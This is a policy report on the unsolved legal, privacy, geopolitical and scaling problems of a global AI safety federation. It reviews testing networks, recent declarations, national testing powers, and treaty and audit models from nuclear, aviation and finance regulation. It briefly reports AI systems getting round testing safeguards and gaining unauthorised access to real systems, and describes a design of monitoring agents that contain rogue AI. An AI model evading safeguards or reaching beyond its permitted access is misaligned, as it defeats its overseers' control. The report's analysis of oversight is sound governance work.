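# Legal authority, privacy, great-power rivalry and growth: the unsolved problems of a global AI safety federation

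## What a global AI safety federation would be and what exists so far

A global AI safety federation would be a standing network of national and regional bodies that test advanced AI systems, warn one another of dangers and perhaps act together across borders. Members would share rules, information and some decisions, but each would keep its own legal identity and still answer to its own government. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models), is the kind of body that would join. A central staff, the secretariat, would receive information from members, check it and pass it on. As of December 2026, no federation with its own powers exists. Several weaker arrangements do, and many governments asked for something stronger in the autumn of 2026.

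The case for a federation is that a company can train a frontier model in one country and offer it in most others, but the legal power to inspect that company or order it to stop (enforcement jurisdiction) belongs to states, and a state normally has it only on its own territory. Connecting the national bodies would help, but it raises four problems. The first is authority, or who may compel whom. The second is privacy, because the records that explain an AI incident (an event in which an AI system causes harm) often include people's chat logs and account details. The third is rivalry, above all between the United States and China. The fourth is growth, because each new member is another government to reach agreement with and each new model needs testing.

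### Network, treaty body, regulator

A federation differs from other forms of international cooperation in who makes decisions and who must carry them out. Members of a loose network meet, compare notes and publish advice that any of them can ignore. States create a treaty body through a binding agreement that sets the body's powers. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and nonproliferation. A world regulator would go further and give orders directly to companies, without going through national authorities.

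Members of a federation accept more obligations than members of a loose network, but keep more control than they would under a world regulator. They take on a few real duties, such as passing on a warning within a fixed time, and each carries them out at home under its own law. A federation could also be a treaty body if states founded it by treaty, but it would work through national institutions rather than its own inspectors.

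UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have all called for a central body for AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), who describe these calls in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, disagree with them. They think AI moves too fast, and governments understand it too little, to rely on one regulator. They prefer many overlapping forums, which can try different approaches and carry on when one fails. Their model is the internet, whose technical standards come from a loose collection of organisations with limited government involvement. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, since AI raises many more questions of public policy than domain names do, and internet engineers had to add security and privacy afterwards. They also expect the deepest cooperation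 among like-minded allies, with narrower common ground in any wider group.

That argument is strong for research and standards, where duplicated work does little harm, but weaker for emergencies. If a dangerous model turns up in one country, ten overlapping forums don't oblige anyone to alert other countries. A federation would keep the decentralized structure that Kerry and colleagues favour and add a few duties.

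### Five functions, in rising order of intrusion

The mildest thing a federation could do is share methods: institutes explain to one another how they test and agree on good practice.

Joint testing comes next, in which several institutes put the same model through the same evaluation (a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves) and compare results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of testing institutes, separates grading answers from producing them. Grading should always use the same criteria and the same graders, but prompts and settings sometimes have to differ, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. Two honest institutes can therefore report different abilities for the same model because one was better at elicitation, the work of drawing those abilities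 out.

Warning means telling the other members about an AI incident, or a near miss, in time for them to act on it. This requires someone with a duty to report and someone ready to receive the report. Verification means using evidence, rather than trust, to check that a state or company is keeping a commitment. Inspectors might read training records or visit a data centre. Intervention, the most intrusive of the five, means the federation would make a developer restrict, pause or shut down a model, perhaps in several countries at once.

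| Function | Authority | Privacy | Rivalry | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Slight: institutes can publish as they like | Slight: methods rarely concern a person | Slight, except for tests that touch on weapons | Slight: another reader costs almost nothing |
| Joint testing | Moderate: someone must get access to the model | Moderate: test data can include real users' text | Sharp: results reveal what a rival's models can do | Moderate: more testers and languages to align |
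| Warning | Moderate: someone must have a duty to report | Sharp: logs and account records identify people | Moderate: a warning helps both sides but exposes a weakness | Sharp: reports multiply with users and models |
| Verification | Sharp: inspectors need a right of entry | Moderate: training records can hold personal data | Sharp: inspection can double as spying | Moderate: inspectors are scarce |
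| Intervention | Sharp: only states can normally give the order | Moderate: tracing a model's users may be necessary | Sharp: stopping a model costs its home state an advantage | Sharp: more governments must agree, and quickly |

These ratings are judgements about what each task requires, and a reasonable person could move several of them by a step. Legal authority gets steadily harder to secure as the functions become more intrusive. Privacy doesn't follow that pattern and is the biggest problem in warning, a function almost everyone supports, because a useful warning has to describe what happened and to whom. Rivalry is already an obstacle to joint testing, which is much less intrusive than inspection.

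### What exists in December 2026

The part of a federation that already works is a network of testers. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", a change AISI described as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. One advantage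 of the narrower remit is that governments can agree on how to measure AI even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

The members' agreements so far are fairly modest. They have produced a list of key practices and open questions, which NIST, the American standards agency, announced in *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. Around their meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they also completed guidance on automated evaluation, the network's first best-practice document. They wrote it for third-party evaluators and limited it to tests that others have already built and that software, often another language model, can grade. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check the automatic grader against human judgement on a sample, avoid tests so easy that the best models all score near the top, and watch for models that were trained on the questions.

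The omissions matter more for a federation because they include the tests that bear most directly on misuse and loss of control. The institutes left out red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model's safeguards), AI agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of whether a model makes a user more capable than an internet search would, and the interpretation of results. AISI reports that agents will get particular attention in the next round.

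NAAIMES can issue guidance but cannot compel anyone to follow it, and a member institute can demand from a developer only what its national law authorizes. The members' funding is also very unequal. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one.

China is not in NAAIMES. On 16 July 2026, it and other states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with headquarters in that city and 29 founding members. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them, none of which belongs to NAAIMES either. WAICO therefore has the legal form that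 NAAIMES lacks, but its stated aims of promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair are broad. Xinhua reports no power to test a model, inspect a site or give an order, so on the public evidence WAICO cannot compel a developer, and it is unclear what it could require of its members.

Both camps meet at the United Nations. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel assesses evidence and stays out of politics, while the Dialogue is where governments and others discuss what to do. The Panel must present its findings at every Dialogue. It released a preliminary report in July 2026 and, in September, a brief on loss of human control, which WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) mentions. The Dialogue has met once, in Geneva, and will meet again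 in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

Neither can compel anyone. NYU CIC's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the conclusion of the first Dialogue's chairs that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Their successors, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must get governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities in time for a UN review in September 2027. If they succeed, the result would be at most soft law, meaning rules that states or companies are expected to follow but that are not legally binding.

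A group of leaders has asked for more than that in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. It carries 22 names, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan (also a founder of WAICO) and the president of the European Commission. The leaders cite recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They want mandatory testing of models before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable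 verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Støre compared that institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and Guterres immediately endorsed the idea. Its powers would extend to verification but not intervention, and it would call a meeting when a model crosses a threshold. The leaders address their demand for mandatory testing to companies and do not settle who would make the testing mandatory. The Call creates no agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It does not compel anyone to act, including its signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) reviewed the list in *Dutch government publishes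 frontier AI control call*.

Three of those absentees came forward seven weeks later. On 9 November 2026 Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security together with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies signed too: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta are not on the list. (Readers may also meet the declaration under the title of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version.)

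The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out three commitments:

1. A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, and they see a role for NAAIMES in making methods and results comparable.
2. Responsibility for every actor according to its role. Developers promise to disclose capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law must say who answers for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders.
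3. Information sharing and early warning, with a common way to classify incidents, timely news of serious ones, and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The Declaration's real advance on the Call is that companies signed it, but much of its wording is soft. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They keep control of the shutdown mechanisms, and no outside body gains a right to use them. The Declaration leaves out the institution that the September signatories wanted. On incidents, the Paris signatories see value in exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported the French safety group CeSIA's objection that the text lacks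 teeth. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The Declaration cannot compel anyone, so any force it has depends on the national authorities whose standards the signatories promise to meet.

The membership lists overlap little. Canada is the only member of NAAIMES that signed both the Call and the Declaration. The United States and China signed neither text.

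Britain hopes to bring both of them into talks through the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and is kept out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That offer doesn't depend on a signed agreement, and lending testers from strong institutes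 to weaker ones is much of what a federation would do in practice.

The Compact is still a proposal and binds no one. AISI told Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Compact would need President Donald Trump's agreement to cover the United States, but he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the Associated Press noted.

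### A federation of software agents

The most ambitious design comes from outside government and uses software to monitor AI. In *AI Domain and The Global Rapid Response and Intelligence Network (GRRIN)*, Jon Kurishita anticipates that billions of AI agents, from many makers with different aims, may one day operate at once. Checking models one at a time would then miss interactions between agents, as well as any agents built outside oversight. He considers central control of all the world's AI impractical and undesirable.

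His alternative has three parts. An "AI Domain" is a physical, logical or organisational perimeter within which every agent runs under the same policies. A local copy of an oversight program, the Dynamic Policy Layer, enforces these policies in real time, and no agent inside may be fully autonomous. Outside the domains, the rapid-response network GRRIN uses specialised agents to detect rogue AI systems, contain them and share intelligence about them, which Kurishita likens to an immune system. A Federation of Ethical Agents, whose members are AI agents rather than national institutes, governs both the domains and GRRIN. He would begin with a prototype in a few internal domains, extend it to trusted partners, then expand by offering incentives, with near-global coverage as a long-term aim.

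The design's attraction is speed, because software can respond to a fast-moving agent before a committee of governments can meet. But it goes straight to intervention, the function for which authority is hardest to get. Kurishita gives GRRIN limited powers and says it is not law enforcement, yet its job is to contain agents outside the domains, which will often mean acting on computers whose owners never joined and in countries that never agreed. The incentives to join (better security, reputation and easier compliance with regulation) also appeal least to the people most likely to run a rogue system.

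The federation treats human input as a weighted contribution that cannot bypass its processes. This is meant to prevent any one person from overriding the system, but it is hard to reconcile with the Call's principle that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. A government that signed the Call could hardly hand its emergency powers to a body in which officials have only a weighted say. It would also need some assurance that the monitoring agents do not share the faults of the agents they monitor. Kurishita raises this concern too, asking who watches the watchmen, and lists scalability, governance, privacy and geopolitics among the significant challenges that remain.

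## Choosing the legal basis for its powers

International organisations have only the powers that states give them, so a federation could not enter a data centre or make a company hand over a model unless states authorised it to. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1996, when it declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether the use of nuclear weapons was lawful. The organisation's members had made it responsible for health, and the legality of a weapon fell outside that responsibility.

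This leaves a federation two ways to get power. States can grant it by treaty, or member bodies can use the powers their own parliaments have given them and share what they obtain. Without either, a secretariat that writes to a developer in California has no legal right to a reply.

### What the national institutes can demand today

The second route depends on what the members can do at home, and for most of them that is very little.

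| Body | Can it demand a model or a test? | Can it demand a document? | May it pass the result abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | No, developers volunteer | No | Unclear: a sharing agreement with Britain exists, but the rules for models given to the government are unpublished |
| UK AI Security Institute | No, developers volunteer | No | In principle, within the terms that developers accept |
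| EU AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes | Yes, to foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement |

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has never formally authorised it (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Its staff test frontier models under voluntary agreements, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to them. A body with so little legal authority is easy to interfere with. The White House removed its new head after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. By November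 it had no permanent leader, and the White House had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did not change this. It set up a framework for developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, as Tech Policy Press noted, and both versions rule out any mandatory licence or preclearance. The order's conditions for access include confidentiality and nondisclosure, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI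 Cyber Threats*. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was unknown whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A federation would need to know this before planning any joint test of an American model.

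The United States has a strong power to stop a model, but another part of the government holds it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. The order probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security explains that the Act lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and that Commerce has often used such letters to control chip sales to China. Harvard Law Review found it odd that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries but cut off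 foreigners of every nationality.

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision. CAISI, the American institute that would sit in a federation, therefore cannot insist on examining a model, even though American officials can cut off the rest of the world's access to one in an evening.

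Bills in Congress would close part of that gap. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced a measure in June to put CAISI into law. The institute could then no longer be abolished by memo, but Transformer describes the measure as mostly letting CAISI continue its existing work. The American AI Security Act, which two representatives introduced on 10 November, goes much further. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models, along with information about training and safety tests, before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* gives the review period as 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead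 if the government missed its deadline. This would give the power to an intelligence agency, about the least likely part of any government to share its findings with a multinational secretariat.

For now, binding duties on AI in the United States come mainly from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Federal incident guidance from October is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that six companies are to hire their own external auditors by the end of 2026 under their accord with the administration.

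Britain's AISI has more money and more influence but no more legal power. In 2026 a House of Commons committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, require incident reports or halt unsafe development. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants ministers to decide what risks are acceptable, AISI to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the rules, with power to pause training or prohibit deployment. It did not propose giving AISI any of the missing powers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters in the summer that the government would consider compulsory testing if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. The plans the government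 announced in October contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's Nuala Polo objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

Events in September 2026 showed how fragile voluntary access is. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, as a British official confirmed in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models before UK access* relays a senior official's explanation to Politico that "they're American companies". AISI had already gone without Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could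 withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* quotes a letter in which AISI's director told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had the model. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

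A British statute would have helped only partly. Parliament can make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. A country's laws have little power over a foreign developer that stays out of its market.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception among the three. The AI Act of 2024 makes the Commission the supervisor of general-purpose models. The Commission can require a developer to supply documents and information (Article 91). If these are not enough, or if it suspects a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code (Article 92). It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can also fine the developer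 up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026, so nobody yet knows how the Commission will use them against a large American company.

Article 78 of the Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality arrangement gives adequate protection. The Act's main limits are that it covers foreign developers only when they put a model on the European market and that it exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Office's authority over a model that a company trains in America and uses only in-house is therefore doubtful at best.

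Few other governments have anything comparable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines each provision in the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Sixteen of the twenty deal with at least three of four subjects (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposes a binding duty on a model's developer to have it evaluated, and almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings.

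### Four legal bases compared

Governments have dealt with the same lack of cross-border power in other fields in four main ways. Securities regulators pool their domestic powers through the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). The IAEA's nuclear inspectors work under treaties. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national regulators, and the governments of large markets deny access to countries that do badly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries that fall short and leaves the punishment to banks and investors.

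| Legal basis | Speed of creation | Reach | Sanction | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled national powers (IOSCO) | Months to write, a decade or more for most members to qualify | About 130 regulators, each on its own territory | Exclusion and pressure from peers | A member's law or politics blocks a request |
| Treaty inspectorate (IAEA) | Under four years to found, forty to get wider access | Nearly every state without nuclear weapons | Report to the UN Security Council | The state shuts inspectors out |
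| Audit plus market access (ICAO and US ratings) | Treaty in 1944, universal audits in 1999 | 193 states' regulators | Lost access to valuable routes | Others trust a certificate that should not exist |
| Soft law with economic pressure (FATF) | Under a year to write the standards, about ten to the first list | More than 200 jurisdictions | Costlier banking and lost investment | Paper compliance, and powerful states escape |

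### Pooled national powers

A trader in one country can manipulate shares in a second through a bank account in a third. No securities regulator can follow that trail alone, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 regulators had an urgent reason to trace suspicious dealing. IOSCO adopted its multilateral memorandum in May 2002. The memorandum is not legally binding. What gives it force is the entrance test:

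1. A regulator that wants to join fills in a questionnaire about its legal powers and supplies the statutes. It must show that it can obtain records of trades and bank accounts, identify the people behind them, take or compel statements, and send all this to a foreign counterpart.
2. A team from existing signatories checks the answers, and a committee decides.
3. A regulator whose law falls short cannot sign. IOSCO puts it on a separate list of bodies that have committed themselves to seeking the missing powers from their legislatures.
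4. Once inside, a regulator sends a written request that explains its suspicion and what it needs. The regulator that receives it uses its own powers, under its own law, and passes on the result.
5. The recipient may use the material only for the purposes the memorandum allows and must otherwise keep it confidential. A regulator can refuse a request that would break its domestic law or harm an essential national interest.

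The signatories made 56 requests in 2003 and more than 3,000 in 2015. The waiting list mattered as much as the exchange of information, because a finance ministry could tell its parliament which clause was keeping the country out. In 2016 IOSCO added a more demanding version, for which far fewer regulators have qualified. It covers auditors' working papers, asset freezes, compelled testimony, and telephone and internet records.

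The method was not enough to get audit papers from China. China's securities regulator signed the original memorandum in 2007, which created a channel for sharing documents. But American investigators later could not get the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, because Beijing treated them as potential state secrets. The dispute lasted about a decade and ended only after Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to expel the companies from American exchanges. Under that threat, China signed an inspection agreement with the United States in August 2022.

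An AI version could start quickly because officials would be copying a known form. Each body would state on the questionnaire whether it can compel a developer to provide access to a model, test results and incident records, and whether it may send them to other members. The EU AI Office could answer yes for models on its market. CAISI and AISI would both fail, and evidence from Schwab and colleagues suggests that most of the others would too. The test could still work, because IOSCO's waiting list was designed for regulators in that position, and Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close their domestic gaps before they agree internationally on what to prohibit.

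If Britain follows the Commons committee, its new regulator will hold the powers and AISI the expertise. Under the American bill, the NSA would hold the powers. A federation should therefore let each government name the authority that can compel a developer, with the testing institute joining as its technical partner. The entrance test should assess that authority as well as the institute.

### A treaty inspectorate

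The IAEA is the model leaders cite most often. Norway's prime minister cited it when he launched September's call for control of frontier AI. A state accepts each layer of the agency's authority separately.

The IAEA Statute, in force since 1957, gives inspectors a right of access "at all times to all places and data", but only where a state has accepted safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each then signs its own agreement with the agency. The state declares its material, and inspectors count it, attach seals and install cameras. Under these agreements inspectors mostly visit declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. In response, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol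 in 1997. States that adopt it must report far more about their nuclear industry and let inspectors take environmental samples and visit other places at 24 hours' notice or less. The Protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought it into force.

If inspectors find a breach, the agency's board can declare the state non-compliant and report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the same five states as nuclear powers, and they accept only limited, voluntary inspection of their civilian sites. An equivalent AI treaty would require inspections in every country except the United States and China.

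Iran has tested every layer of the IAEA's legal authority. It has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. It applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, and again from 2016 under the nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. It never ratified the protocol, and it stopped applying it in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left within days.

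Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Afterwards it could no longer check where that material was. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites later in the summer, and in September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards fuller access. Iran declared that arrangement void in November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran. The safeguards agreement remained in force throughout, so Iran was still legally required to admit the inspectors it was keeping out.

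A state therefore has to consent to inspection when it signs a treaty and again each time inspectors arrive. The treaty was still useful because it gave the agency a baseline to measure against, made Iran's refusal a visible breach, and gave other governments a legal ground for responding. But it could not protect inspectors' access in a war, and Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to prepare the attack. A government that fears its rivals will be just as quick to suspect inspectors in its data centres.

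For AI, a treaty is the only one of the four bases that can give outsiders a right of entry. It has support well beyond Western capitals. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, a report for the Chinese-based World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue for a framework centred on the United Nations because countries acting alone struggle to constrain a technology that crosses borders so easily. The obstacle is the United States, which a treaty would not bind if it refused to join. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation in September as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. Treaties also take a long time to agree, even with goodwill. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and its Statute came into force three and a half years later, when very few countries had reactors.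 Frontier models have gone through several generations in less time.

### Audits with a market behind them

Every state controls its own airspace, but airlines need to fly through other countries' airspace. The Chicago Convention of 1944 therefore requires states to recognise the certificates that other states issue to their own aircraft and crews, if the issuing state meets ICAO's minimum standards. For decades nobody systematically checked whether states met those standards. ICAO made its safety audits universal in 1999. The auditors examine the national regulator rather than the airlines, checking whether it has adequate laws, qualified staff and the means to inspect carriers and correct the problems it finds. When they discover a grave weakness, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern", known in the industry as a red flag.

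ICAO cannot ground an airline, so it relies on other states to penalize countries that fall short of its standards. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign regulators by those standards. If it puts a country in Category 2, meaning that the regulator does not meet them, that country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes.

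Outside pressure led Thailand to make real reforms to its aviation oversight, without any outsider giving an order on Thai soil. ICAO audited the Thai regulator in early 2015 and found that it had not properly vetted airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea soon refused new flights by Thai carriers, ICAO issued a red flag in June, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and recertified its international airlines. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025.

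In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues adapt this design. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each state to license and inspect its own developers. Two trade rules would give states a reason to seek certification. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and would refuse to export specialised AI chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. Members would enforce both rules under their own customs and export laws, so the scheme would not need a Security Council vote.

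The export rule looks much easier to enforce than the import rule. Advanced AI chips are physical objects, and only a handful of companies make them or the machines that produce them. Under the import rule, customs officers can't tell which model designed a car part, and users can reach a foreign model through the internet or download one whose weights are public.

Market pressure also affects software differently from aircraft. Schwab and colleagues present two opposing views on whether strict European rules change practice elsewhere. Christoph (2026) argues that they need not, because a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and produce full safety documentation only for Europe. Iradukunda (2025) holds that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that maintaining a separate model for each market costs too much. On that view, Europe's rules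 become the baseline for every developer that signs the code. Iradukunda's argument is stronger for safeguards built in during training than for disclosure, which a company can easily limit to one market.

The biggest difficulty is who would enforce the exclusion. In aviation, the largest market was also the strictest examiner, but in AI the United States has the leading developers and rejects the scheme. Certified states would have to give up the best models to punish it, and few governments would do that unless the United States joined or an accident had changed the politics.

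A federation that recognised its members' certificates would spread one member's mistake to all of them. This happened in aviation when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and regulators around the world largely relied on its judgement. Two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft only after China, the EU and many others had done so. The federation would therefore need the right to retest a sample of models, and a rule letting any member suspend recognition at once and justify it afterwards.

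### Soft law and blacklists

The FATF has no treaty, and its standards are not directly binding. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, it issued forty recommendations the following year, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed themselves to the standards through the FATF or its regional partners. Assessors from other countries review each jurisdiction's laws and how well they work. A jurisdiction with serious gaps normally gets about a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF negotiates an action plan with its government and places it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, the "grey list". To be removed, the country must finish the plan and pass a visit by assessors. The worst cases go on the "black list", and the FATF asks governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them.

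The FATF doesn't fine anyone, but banks treat transactions with a listed country as riskier, sometimes because their own national law requires it, and some drop customers there. In an International Monetary Fund study, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of its annual output on average. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 actions to get off it.

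That is a heavy penalty from a body with no legal power to impose it, and it affects countries unevenly. North Korea and Iran, with little normal banking left to lose, have stayed on the black list for years. The FATF's 2016 review gave the United States its lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but the country never appeared on either list. Other governments can learn to pass the review by enacting laws they barely enforce. Some have also used the standards as an excuse to harass charities, which the FATF tried to stop by revising its recommendation on non-profit organisations in 2023.

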